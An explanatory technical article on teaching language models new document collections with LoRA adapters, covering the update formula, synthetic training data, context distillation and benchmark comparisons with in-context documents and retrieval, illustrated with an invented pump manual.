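# Teaching deployed language models new document collections with LoRA fine-tuning

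## What does it mean to train documents into a model with LoRA?

A large language model predicts the next piece of text from the text that comes before it. Nearly all its information about the world comes from a huge body of training text that ends at some date. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train such a model further with modest computing resources, by leaving the original model unchanged and adjusting only a small set of added numbers. Engineers mostly use LoRA to teach a model a task, such as summarising conversations. A newer and less settled use is to teach it the contents of documents, so that it can answer questions about them without being given the text along with the question.

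Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps runs its customer support on a language model whose training ended last winter. In June the company publishes manuals for a new pump, and customers start asking about it. The model wasn't trained on these manuals, so it can at best make a plausible guess based on older pumps. The company has to put the new text in the prompt, in a searchable store that feeds the prompt, or in the model's weights.

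### Weights, prompts and document stores

Weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next, and a fairly small modern model has about eight billion of them. In training, a program runs text through the model and checks what probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, using far less text. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

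Developers normally stop updating a model's weights before release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The article gives practical reasons for this. If weights changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily push a model towards racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training. Such erosion is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge or skills when it trains on something new. Retraining on all the old data plus the new is the safe remedy, but it is slow and expensive. Assistants that seem to remember a user do so without changing their weights. The software keeps notes in a separate database and consults them when needed.

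The pump company's simplest option is to paste the manuals into the prompt. This is called in-context learning. The model gets its information from the prompt, and its weights don't change. It works immediately, and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) have grown a great deal. According to Transformer, several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, the upper end being about 25 novels. But the text has to be available again for every new conversation, and processing it costs money. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify two constraints, the finite window and computation that grows with the square of the text's length.

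A searchable store avoids the length problem. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits the manuals into passages, finds the ones that best match each question, and puts only those in the prompt. Meta researchers introduced the method in 2020, and chatbots that search the web use a version of it. The method depends on the search finding the relevant passages. Suppose a table in chapter 2 gives the maximum inlet pressure and a note in chapter 9 lowers it for hot liquids. If the search returns the table but misses the note, the model will produce a confident wrong answer. More generally, Back and colleagues write that splitting documents and ranking the passages by similarity can fragment the evidence when prompt space is fixed.

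The remaining option is to fine-tune the model on the manuals, so that their content ends up in the weights. The model can then answer closed-book, meaning with no document text in the prompt. A company could combine these options by training the manuals into the weights and also keeping them in a store. But only fine-tuning changes the model, and that change persists across every conversation that uses the model.

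### The LoRA update

Full fine-tuning produces a second complete copy of the model, with billions of altered parameters (trainable numbers), even when the new material is only a few manuals amounting to some megabytes of text. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) set out to avoid this. They were working at Microsoft with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and each full copy took up 350 gigabytes.

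Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix $W$ takes in a list of numbers $x$, which represents the text at some stage of processing, and turns it into another list, $Wx$. Full fine-tuning adds to $W$ a correction as large as $W$ itself. LoRA restricts that correction to the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

- $W$ is a weight matrix of the base model (the trained model before anyone adds documents to it), with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Training leaves it untouched.
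- $A$ is a trained matrix with $r$ rows and $k$ columns.
- $B$ is a trained matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, so that the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$.
- $r$ is the rank, a whole number that the engineer picks, usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$.
- $\alpha$ is a constant, also picked in advance, that sets how strongly the correction counts.
- $W'$ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses.

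The rank acts as a bottleneck. With $r = 16$, matrix $A$ reduces a list of, say, 4,096 numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the entire correction to the output is computed from just 16 numbers.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries, so LoRA trains 131,072 parameters for this matrix, or 0.78% of the original number. Doubling the rank doubles the number of trained parameters.

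Repeating this calculation for every matrix gives the number of trained parameters for a whole model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the total at 0.70 billion for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, when LoRA is applied to every layer at rank 256. At rank 16, the total would be roughly 44 million, about half of one per cent of the model. Engineers can reduce the count further by adapting only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which relate each token to the others. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by also adapting the other large blocks, called MLP layers. The improvement did not come from having more parameters, since LoRA on the MLP layers alone at rank 128 beat LoRA on attention alone at rank 256 with about the same number.

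Before training, Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted model starts out behaving exactly like the base model and gradually moves away from it during training. Setting both matrices to zero would give the same starting point, but neither matrix would ever change, because the update to each is zero when the other is zero. With $A$ random, $B$ can change at the first step, and $A$ can change once $B$ is no longer zero.

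The factor $\alpha/r$ mostly saves the engineer from retuning after every change of rank. Without it, a higher rank would add more terms to the sum and make the correction larger at the same training settings. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. Early in training, Thinking Machines' learning curves for different ranks were so nearly identical that they suspected a bug had made their code ignore the rank. They used $\alpha = 32$ throughout, which doubles the product at rank 16.

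Hu and colleagues expected such a narrow correction to be enough because they conjectured that the change in each matrix during adaptation also has low rank. They built on earlier findings that large models can adapt to a task by changing their weights in a small number of directions. In GPT-3, the matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, but a LoRA rank of one or two was sufficient for the tasks they tried. This result strongly supports the conjecture for task adaptation.

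### Attached and merged adapters

The trained matrices $A$ and $B$ from all the layers make up the adapter. It is a small file, and there are two ways to run a model with it.

An engineer can keep the adapter separate from the base model. For each token, the system computes $Wx$ from the base model and $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ from the adapter, and adds the two. This requires a little extra computation, but the base weights stay unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the original model. Many adapters can also share one base model. Thinking Machines note that a single server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch, and that common serving software such as vLLM and SGLang supports this. The pump company could have one adapter for each product line, and the firm that hosts its model could serve other customers' adapters from the same machine.

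The other option is to do the addition once, in advance, and store $W'$ in place of $W$. The merged model has the same size and speed as the base model. In 2021 this was an advantage over an older family of methods, which inserted extra layers into the network. Hu and colleagues found that these methods slowed GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30 per cent on single short requests. However, merging makes requests that need different adapters harder to batch together, because each merged model is a separate set of weights. An engineer who has kept $A$ and $B$ can subtract their product and get $W$ back, apart from rounding error. Without those two matrices or a copy of the original weights, the engineer cannot tell from the merged file which part of each number came from the manuals.

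LoRA adapters take up much less storage than fully fine-tuned copies of a model. Hu and colleagues adapted only two matrices per layer of GPT-3, at rank 4, and got an adapter of 35 megabytes. A hundred such adapters plus one base model take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take up 35 terabytes. LoRA also reduced memory use during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

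### From tasks to facts

None of this establishes that an adapter can store the contents of a manual. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to adapt models to tasks, and each training example pairs an input with a target. For summarisation, the input is an article and the target is its summary. For database queries, the input is a question in plain English and the target is the matching line of code. The article is in the prompt during both training and use, so the adapter has to learn how to summarise. In closed-book answering, the prompt holds only the question, so the adapter has to supply facts from the manual, such as the inlet pressure.

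Thinking Machines argues that in reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and training rewards the correct answers, each attempt yields about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right. Their run on a set of mathematics problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the model had to absorb at most about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters, and it did as well as full fine-tuning. In training on text, by contrast, every token can carry information that the model did not have. A manual full of part numbers and tolerances is close to the worst case, because the model could predict little of it from its earlier training.

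For ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and worked reasoning, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the dataset did not exceed the adapter's capacity. Beyond that point, LoRA learned less efficiently. They also report general agreement that LoRA does worse in settings that resemble pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns most of its facts. A company's manuals are about the size of a fine-tuning dataset, but their content is more like pre-training data. The article also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether a model gives the right pressure when a customer asks for it.

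Back and colleagues note that several groups had used LoRA adapters as knowledge stores inside larger systems, but had reported gains for the whole system without establishing how much the adapter itself could hold. So they tested the adapter itself with fictional names and phone numbers. A phone number cannot be inferred from a name, and invented pairs cannot have been in the model's earlier training, so a correct answer has to come from the adapter. They conclude that an adapter can store such facts up to a limit, that it can fail badly in some configurations, and that it is rarely a complete solution without also using the prompt or a document store.

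### The dispute over continual learning

Training documents into a model with LoRA is rarely a complete solution. It still attracts more interest than such a method normally would, because it bears on a dispute about whether AI systems need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new material and experience after deployment without losing what they learned before.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that current models do not get better at a job over time as a person would, which he called "a huge huge problem". He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and having the next one play from written notes on what went wrong. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast with language models, and found that a model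 would pick up his preferences during a session and lose them all at the end. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human for any white-collar work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that continual learning is important and includes it in his idea of a very capable system. In a November 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to make up for it. He pictures a superintelligent system as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

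Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that the missing ability is much of an obstacle. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training and in-context learning might be enough to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He considers in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job, and noted that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and that one route is to make the context longer. His colleague Sholto Douglas, the most optimistic of the four, predicts that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer.

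In the February interview, Patel suggested that coding tools had advanced so fast because a codebase is a written record of the work, which most jobs lack. Amodei answered that this supports his case, because if putting the code in the prompt gives the model what a new employee takes six months to learn, then the prompt is enough.

Like the codebase, the pump manuals contain everything the assistant needs in writing. If they all fit into the prompt, the assistant can already work from the prompt, so the argument for training them into the weights has to rest on cost, speed or quality. Patel mostly finds current models lacking in the unwritten part of a job, and an adapter trained once on a fixed set of manuals doesn't supply that either. The adapter also stops learning when its training run ends, just like the model under it. Success with documents would therefore be a fairly small step towards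 continual learning in Patel's sense. In Amodei's view, it would be useful for material that is too long, or used too often, to process afresh each time.

### Practice in 2026

In early 2026, Transformer described leading models' weights as generally frozen after deployment, with long prompts, retrieval and LoRA as the available workarounds. Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building commercial applications, let customers apply LoRA to Gemini models. A customer could in principle use this to train a model on manuals, but the service's existence does not show that customers do so or that it works well for facts. The article also said that OpenAI and Anthropic probably use similar tools, but this is a guess.

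In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an undated podcast interview, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin said their start-up, Engram, trains a separate model for each team on the documents and conversations in that team's workspace. It uses several kinds of adapters, including LoRA. They named Notion, Microsoft and the legal-AI company Harvey as partners. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it is easiest with open-weight models. For a closed model, Engram needs an agreement with the developer.

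Biderman claimed that such a model can sometimes answer a question in 100 tokens when the best general models would need 100,000, because it does not have to search and reread. These claims come from a company describing its own product on a venture capital firm's podcast, and the interview includes no test results to support them. The founders were fairly restrained about teaching a model individual facts. Lin saw no point in using a model's capacity for details like the length of a particular bridge, and Biderman said it was a challenge to imprint facts that change all the time. They expect some knowledge to stay outside the model, and said the hard part is deciding which.

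Neither account shows whether any large developer had begun, by late 2026, to train newly published documents into the weights of a general product that was already deployed.

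## How is a document collection turned into an adapter?

The usual method is to split the pump company's manuals into pieces and have a language model write questions, summaries and rewrites from each piece. The company trains the adapter's LoRA weights on this generated text, called synthetic training data, because an adapter trained directly on the manuals would answer questions poorly. It then tests the adapter with questions that it kept out of training.

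Here is an invented paragraph from the manual of a pump called the KP-40, which will serve as the example at each step:

> The shaft seal is part 7731-C. Replace it every 8,000 operating hours, or every 5,000 hours if the liquid is hotter than 80 °C. Close the inlet valve and let the casing cool before removing the seal cover.

### Splitting the documents

A language model that has to write 20 questions about a 300-page manual will miss most of it. Engineers therefore cut each document into pieces of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens and have the model write questions about each one. In tests on long texts, Back and colleagues used pieces of 768 tokens for one dataset and 2,048 for another, and let neighbouring pieces share about a tenth of their text. Without the overlap, a cut could separate the 8,000-hour rule from its exception for hot liquids.

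Splitting can also remove information that a question needs. The example paragraph doesn't name the pump, because the name is on the manual's title page. A generator that sees only this paragraph may write "Which part is the shaft seal?", which has a different answer for every pump the company sells. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, had this problem when they reused a reading test for closed-book answering, so they put the article's title and author in front of every question. Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, instructed their question-writing model to include names, dates and numbers to make clear what each question was about. The pump company can likewise give the generator the manual's title with each piece.

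### Why raw text works poorly

Training on the split manuals as they are, by next-token prediction, is the simplest next step, but it often fails. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed why in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They wrote one six-sentence biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, and trained small language models from scratch on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and asked them the same kinds of questions about the other half.

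The models had been trained on the biographies of the second half of the people and could reproduce them, but could answer hardly any of the questions. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings didn't help. In the worst case, accuracy was 0%. Accuracy rose sharply when Allen-Zhu and Li used several differently worded biographies of each person or shuffled the sentences.

To find out why, they checked whether they could read a person's details from the model's internal state at the person's name. When the model had been trained on one fixed wording, they mostly could not, because it had tied each fact to all the words before it. When it had been trained on varied wordings, they could read almost all the details there. Similarly, a model trained only on the KP-40 paragraph may learn that "7731-C" follows "The shaft seal is part" without connecting that number to the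 KP-40. It could complete the manual's sentence and still fail when a customer asks which seal to order.

Mixing questions into the training text from the start also worked. A model trained on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one biography. A model trained on more natural biographies, written by a language model, answered 77.7% correctly.

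These small models were trained on almost nothing except biographies. An eight-billion-parameter model has already been trained on many facts in many wordings, so the pump company should expect raw text to produce a score above zero. The score should still be poor, as later tests with LoRA confirm.

### Questions, summaries and rewrites

Back and colleagues tried three kinds of synthetic training data, all written by GPT-4.1. They asked for a set number of question-answer pairs, distinct summaries or distinct rewrites of each document. A rewrite had to keep the names and key details, use different words and sentence structures, and stay about as long as the original. For the KP-40 paragraph, the results might look like this:

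| Format | Generated text |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | Which shaft seal fits the KP-40? Part 7731-C. |
| Question and answer | How often does a KP-40 need a new shaft seal if it pumps liquid at 95 °C? Every 5,000 operating hours. |
| Summary | The KP-40's shaft seal, part 7731-C, is due for replacement every 8,000 operating hours, or every 5,000 with liquid above 80 °C. |
| Rewrite | On the KP-40, use shaft seal 7731-C. Fit a new one after 8,000 hours of running, or after 5,000 when the pump handles liquid above 80 °C. Before you take off the seal cover, shut the inlet valve and wait for the casing to cool. |

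The summary omits the safety instruction, which is normal for a summary. If the company trained the adapter only on summaries, the training data would not include that instruction.

The test material was the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers, with 30 questions on each. A third of the questions asked for stated facts, a third for relationships between ideas, and a third for the logic of the whole text. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 7 to 9 means mostly correct, 4 to 6 means partly correct with a significant error or omission, and 1 to 3 means on topic but wrong. The average scores were:

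| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 3.187 | 4.587 | 947 |
| 40 questions | 5.893 | 5.409 | 1,401 |
| 8 summaries and 40 questions | 6.380 | 5.662 | 2,995 |
| 4 rewrites and 40 questions | 6.650 | 5.427 | 3,004 |
| All of these together | 6.822 | 5.614 | 4,088 |

On Llama, replacing the original text with questions accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The adapters all trained for 1,000 steps, so the one trained only on the original text got as much training as the others, but with the same sentences repeated more often.

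The case for using every format is weaker on Qwen. Questions still helped, but the full mixture did slightly worse than questions and summaries alone, and the total gain over raw text was about one point. Back and colleagues also acknowledge that training on questions may have an advantage because the test consists of questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the training data and graded the answers, which could favour adapters that picked up its style. Two older measures that count shared words gave the same rankings, so such a bias probably doesn't explain the main result.

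The choice of question generator also affects the quality of the adapter. Back and colleagues compared 20 questions per document from GPT-4.1 with 20 from the small model they were about to train, and the GPT-4.1 questions consistently gave better adapters. They limited the comparison to 20 because the small models could not reliably produce 40. They suggest that the stronger model's questions were more accurate and covered more of the text. The pump company would therefore do well to pay for a strong generator, since it only needs to generate the data once.

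### EntiGraph and SEAL

Yang and colleagues found that extra paraphrases of a document soon stop helping. Each paraphrase of the KP-40 paragraph connects the same facts in much the same way, however many times the generator rewords it.

Their alternative, EntiGraph, first has a language model list the important names, objects and ideas in a document. The model then receives the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes a passage about how they are related in that document. For the KP-40 manual, the list might include the shaft seal, the inlet valve, hot liquids and the casing. The model could then write one passage on how hot liquids shorten the life of the seal, and another on why the casing has to cool before anyone opens the seal cover.

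The number of possible passages grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ groups of three, so 30 items give 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Yang and colleagues used both pairs and groups of three. They started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens from them, about 350 times as much text.

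After training on this synthetic text, Llama 3 8B answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions with no articles in the prompt. Training improved its accuracy by 80% as much as having the articles available did. Accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same results for both EntiGraph and paraphrasing.

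Yang and colleagues used continued pretraining rather than LoRA. Continued pretraining runs the model's original training procedure on new text. They showed that a model can learn the contents of a small collection from varied text. However, an adapter may be too small to store what it would learn from 455 million tokens.

In EntiGraph, a person decides what kind of text the generator should write, whereas in SEAL the model learns this. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, which Back and colleagues describe as using reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own training data. For the KP-40, such a model might learn to spell out consequences, for instance that a pump running day and night needs a new seal about every eleven months.

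Nobody can tell how good a piece of training text is by reading it. SEAL has to train a model on each of many candidate texts and test the results before its generator improves. Back and colleagues consider that this loop takes too much compute for SEAL to be practical in many settings. A pump company with one set of manuals would get more for its money from a strong generator and a good prompt.

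### Curating the answers

Generated data also needs editing. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters for a small Gemma model on 15 documents and at first got 57.7% accuracy on held-out questions. Doubling the rank from 32 to 64 added only three points. The validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts examples kept out of its training, never fell below 0.287, whereas it had reached 0.046 with an earlier dataset from a paid model. Figuerola Hurtado concluded from the higher loss that the newer data was too hard to learn.

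The generator had picked too many obscure details and written its answers as long clauses. Figuerola Hurtado cut the answers to between one and six words, dropped the trivia and removed duplicates. The validation loss then fell to 0.056, and accuracy rose to 85.7%. In the pump example, this editing would shorten "The shaft seal should be replaced after 5,000 operating hours if the pumped liquid is hotter than 80 °C" to "5,000 operating hours". The adapter then has to learn only the fact, not a particular phrasing of it.

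One independent researcher did this work, using a single random seed and a model compressed to four bits per weight. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the test may have changed along with the training data. Each fact came with eight questions for training and two for testing, so when the researcher dropped an obscure fact, its test questions were probably dropped too. The number of test questions ranged from 1,772 to 3,990 across the runs. A fairer comparison would test both adapters on the same fixed set of questions.

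Short answers are also easier to get right. The scoring accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, was part of it, or shared enough words with it. Figuerola Hurtado rescored 3,792 saved answers by exact match to see whether this leniency explained the advantage of short answers, and the advantage grew. The scoring rule therefore wasn't the cause, but it's still unclear how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from easier questions. In a later test with 99 documents, rewriting the answers for the 51 older ones raised accuracy on questions with known answers from 61.6% to 68.4%. The benefit is probably real but smaller than 28 points.

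Figuerola Hurtado also added EntiGraph-style text to the curated data. Accuracy went from 84.0% to 82.1%, about the difference expected between two identical runs. This suggests that a company with good questions for a small collection can leave EntiGraph out. The result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who worked without curated questions and at a much larger scale.

Dropping trivia is riskier for a manual than for an article. A curator could easily remove the number 7731-C as trivia, but customers will ask for it, and the model can't guess an arbitrary string from anything else. Figuerola Hurtado's pipeline also required the generator to attach an exact quotation from the source to every claim, a safeguard that suits manuals better. A program can check that the quotation is in the manual, but someone still has to check that the answer follows from it. For example, the generator could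 write that a KP-40 always needs a new seal every 8,000 hours and support this with a genuine quotation that stops just before the exception.

### Next-token prediction and context distillation

Once the training data is ready, the engineer chooses the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. In next-token prediction, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the written answer. The engineer can leave the question's tokens out of the loss, as Figuerola Hurtado did, because the adapter only has to produce the answers.

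Context distillation uses more information from each answer. It relies on the fact that the base model can already answer well when the paragraph is in its prompt. The base model with the paragraph acts as a teacher, and the same model with the adapter but without the paragraph is the student. Training adjusts the adapter until the student's probabilities match the teacher's:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_0(\cdot\mid d,q,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\Big)$$

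$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

- $d$ is the document text and $q$ is the question.
- $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer.
- $p_0$ gives the base model's probabilities for the next token.
- $p_\theta$ gives the probabilities with the adapter attached, where $\theta$ stands for all the numbers in $A$ and $B$.
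- $v$ runs over every token in the model's vocabulary.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. It weights each token by the teacher's probability for it, so the penalty is largest when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher gives a high one.

Suppose the question is how often a KP-40 needs a new seal when it pumps liquid at 95 °C and, for simplicity, each number of hours is one token. The teacher assigns 90% probability to 5,000, 8% to 8,000 and 2% to everything else. Before training, the student assigns them 10%, 30% and 60%, and the divergence is about 1.80. If training brings the student to 85%, 11% and 4%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Next-token prediction would have used only the correct answer, 5,000, while distillation also teaches the student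 that 8,000 is the only serious alternative.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues compared the two losses for LoRA on Qwen3-8B and kept everything else the same. They trained one adapter per document and repeated each test three times:

| Documents | Distillation | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional patient records (LongHealth) | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Articles and stories (QuALITY) | 73.7 | 70.7 |
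| Research papers (QASPER) | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Company earnings reports (FinQA) | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| IT support notes (TechQA) | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| Average | 64.6 | 60.9 |

Distillation scored higher on all five, though the difference on the support notes was well within the variation between runs. The largest gain was on the earnings reports, where the model has to find the right figures and put them into a formula.

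Deep context distillation, introduced by Caccia and colleagues (2025), also trains the student to match the teacher's internal states at every layer, which takes more computation. Back and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 29.07 and LoRA scored 27.05 on questions about long stories, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. On multiple-choice questions about articles and stories, it got 30.21% right, below both LoRA (42.42%) and the base model without any adapter (32.01%). With Qwen3-8B, deep context distillation also did better than LoRA on the first test and worse on the second. The comparison was between whole methods, so the loss may not be the only reason for the differences. For now, the evidence is stronger for the simpler form of distillation.

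Distillation also requires the teacher to process the document and record its probabilities for every answer, and the loss as written requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore used a large model, GPT-OSS 120B, to write the questions and Qwen3-8B itself to answer them. If the pump company does this and its own model gets the exception for hot liquids wrong, the adapter will learn the same mistake.

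### Layers, learning rate and testing

The remaining choices are the adapter's rank, which limits how much it can hold, and which layers get LoRA matrices. Thinking Machines had already found that the feed-forward (MLP) layers matter more than the attention layers for ordinary fine-tuning, and Back and colleagues found the same for facts. They trained adapters on invented phone numbers and on deliberately false statements, such as Paris being in Italy. Adapters applied only to the feed-forward layers beat those applied only to the attention layers in every setting.

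Back and colleagues also compared the first 16 of Llama's 32 layers with the last 16. The early layers generally stored more, and on the false statements they sometimes did better than all 32. But training only selected layers was less stable, and some low-rank runs on the phone numbers failed to learn reliably. The researchers kept LoRA on all layers for their main experiments, which is the safer choice for a company that doesn't want to run many trials.

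The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the numbers in $A$ and $B$. Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning. They have no satisfactory theory for this ratio. Their *lora primer* warns that people often mistakenly keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA. For runs of under about 100 steps, the best ratio seems to be closer to 15. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and a short run ends before $B$ has grown much.

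Thinking Machines worked with instructions and reasoning problems, so the factor of ten is only a starting point for documents. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used a learning rate for LoRA that was five times their rate for full fine-tuning. The settings in the document experiments varied a good deal:

| | Back and colleagues (paper introductions) | Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues | Figuerola Hurtado (15 documents) |
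|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | All | Feed-forward | Feed-forward |
| Rank | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| α | 16 | 128 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| Examples per step | 8 | 64 | 8 |

Findings differ on whether the learning rate has to change with the rank. In Thinking Machines' tests, the best value changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the opposite observation, that the best value shifts whenever the rank changes. In Figuerola Hurtado's test on 99 documents, going from rank 128 to rank 256 lowered accuracy on questions with known answers from 55.2% to 46.7%, but halving the learning rate raised it to 61.6%. Because a twofold change in learning rate can determine whether a larger adapter looks better or worse, it is worth trying a few learning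 rates after every change of rank.

The training run takes fairly little computation. Thinking Machines calculate that a LoRA step takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of a full fine-tuning step. For a matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, full fine-tuning needs about $3N^2$ multiplications per token, a third of them to work out how to change $W$. LoRA doesn't change $W$, so it needs $2N^2$, plus $6Nr$ for the two thin matrices. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, this is 67% of the full amount. The main training stage for Figuerola Hurtado's 15 documents took between an hour and an hour and a half on an Apple computer.

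The company then tests the adapter on the questions it held out. These must cover facts in the training data, because an adapter can't supply a part number it wasn't trained on, but their wording must be new. If the training data included "Which shaft seal fits the KP-40?", the test could include "What seal should I order for my KP-40?" A harder test is to reverse the question: "Which pump takes seal 7731-C?" Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model trained on a statement in one direction often fails in the other. The company can also ask whether a KP-40 seal that has run for 6,000 hours in liquid at 110 °C is due for replacement, which requires the adapter to apply the exception. The test should include questions that the manual doesn't answer, such as how loud the pump is, to see whether the model makes something up.

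Scoring answers by the words they share with a reference answer can be misleading. In one of Back and colleagues' examples, the reference answer was a full sentence naming a planning program called Diffuser, and the adapter's answer was just the name. A word-overlap measure scored this 0.20 out of 1, while the GPT-4.1 judge scored it 10 out of 10. For part numbers and service intervals, the company can check whether the answer contains the right number. For the instruction about the inlet valve and the hot casing, it needs a person or a judge model to check that the answer includes both precautions.

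## How does answering from an adapter compare with reading the documents?

A model usually answers better with the right text in its prompt than with a LoRA adapter trained on that text. In the broadest recent comparison, the adapter improved answers about four fifths as much as the text did. Some tests have favoured the adapter, but much of that result comes from how the tests were designed. The adapter has a clearer advantage in cost, but only when people ask about the same documents many times.

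*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), by Ovadia and colleagues, was an early comparison. According to Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, it found that RAG consistently beat unsupervised fine-tuning (training on the raw text alone) at giving a model new facts. Ovadia and colleagues tested neither training on questions and answers nor LoRA, so their result doesn't show how a well-made adapter would compare with RAG.

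### With the right document supplied

To compare the methods on equal terms, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues at Amazon generated 40,000 training examples for each of five collections and used the same examples for every method that needs training. They trained one adapter per document and, for each question, attached the adapter for the document that held the answer. The prompt contained only instructions and the question. They also tested the model with the whole document in its prompt, and with no document.

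These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, out of 100 and averaged over three runs:

| Method | Patient records | Articles and stories | Research papers | Earnings reports | IT support notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| Cartridges | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
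| Compaction | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Document in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |

The low scores without a document show that the model did not already know most of the answers. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA even though it can change every weight. It was weakest on the research papers and earnings reports, where the scoring penalises badly formed answers. The researchers link this to catastrophic forgetting.

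On the IT support notes, LoRA scored within half a point of putting the document in the prompt, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, but on the earnings reports it scored almost 18 points lower. The earnings questions require the model to pick several figures out of text and tables and combine them in a formula, so one misremembered number makes the answer wrong. A pump manual resembles both collections. "Which seal fits the KP-40?" is like a support question, and a service schedule is a table of numbers like those in the earnings reports.

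The support notes average only about 1,500 tokens, each had its own adapter, and the researchers attached the correct one every time. But customers don't say which document their question is about, and LoRA's scores fell sharply when software had to search for several adapters and merge them.

Putting the document in the prompt beat LoRA by 18 points on a second model, Gemma-3-12B, compared with 9 points on Qwen. On Gemma, the document in the prompt averaged 68.9, Compaction 65.2 and LoRA 50.8. Cartridges, which had beaten LoRA on Qwen, dropped to 37.3. Both models are mid-sized, and larger models might behave differently.

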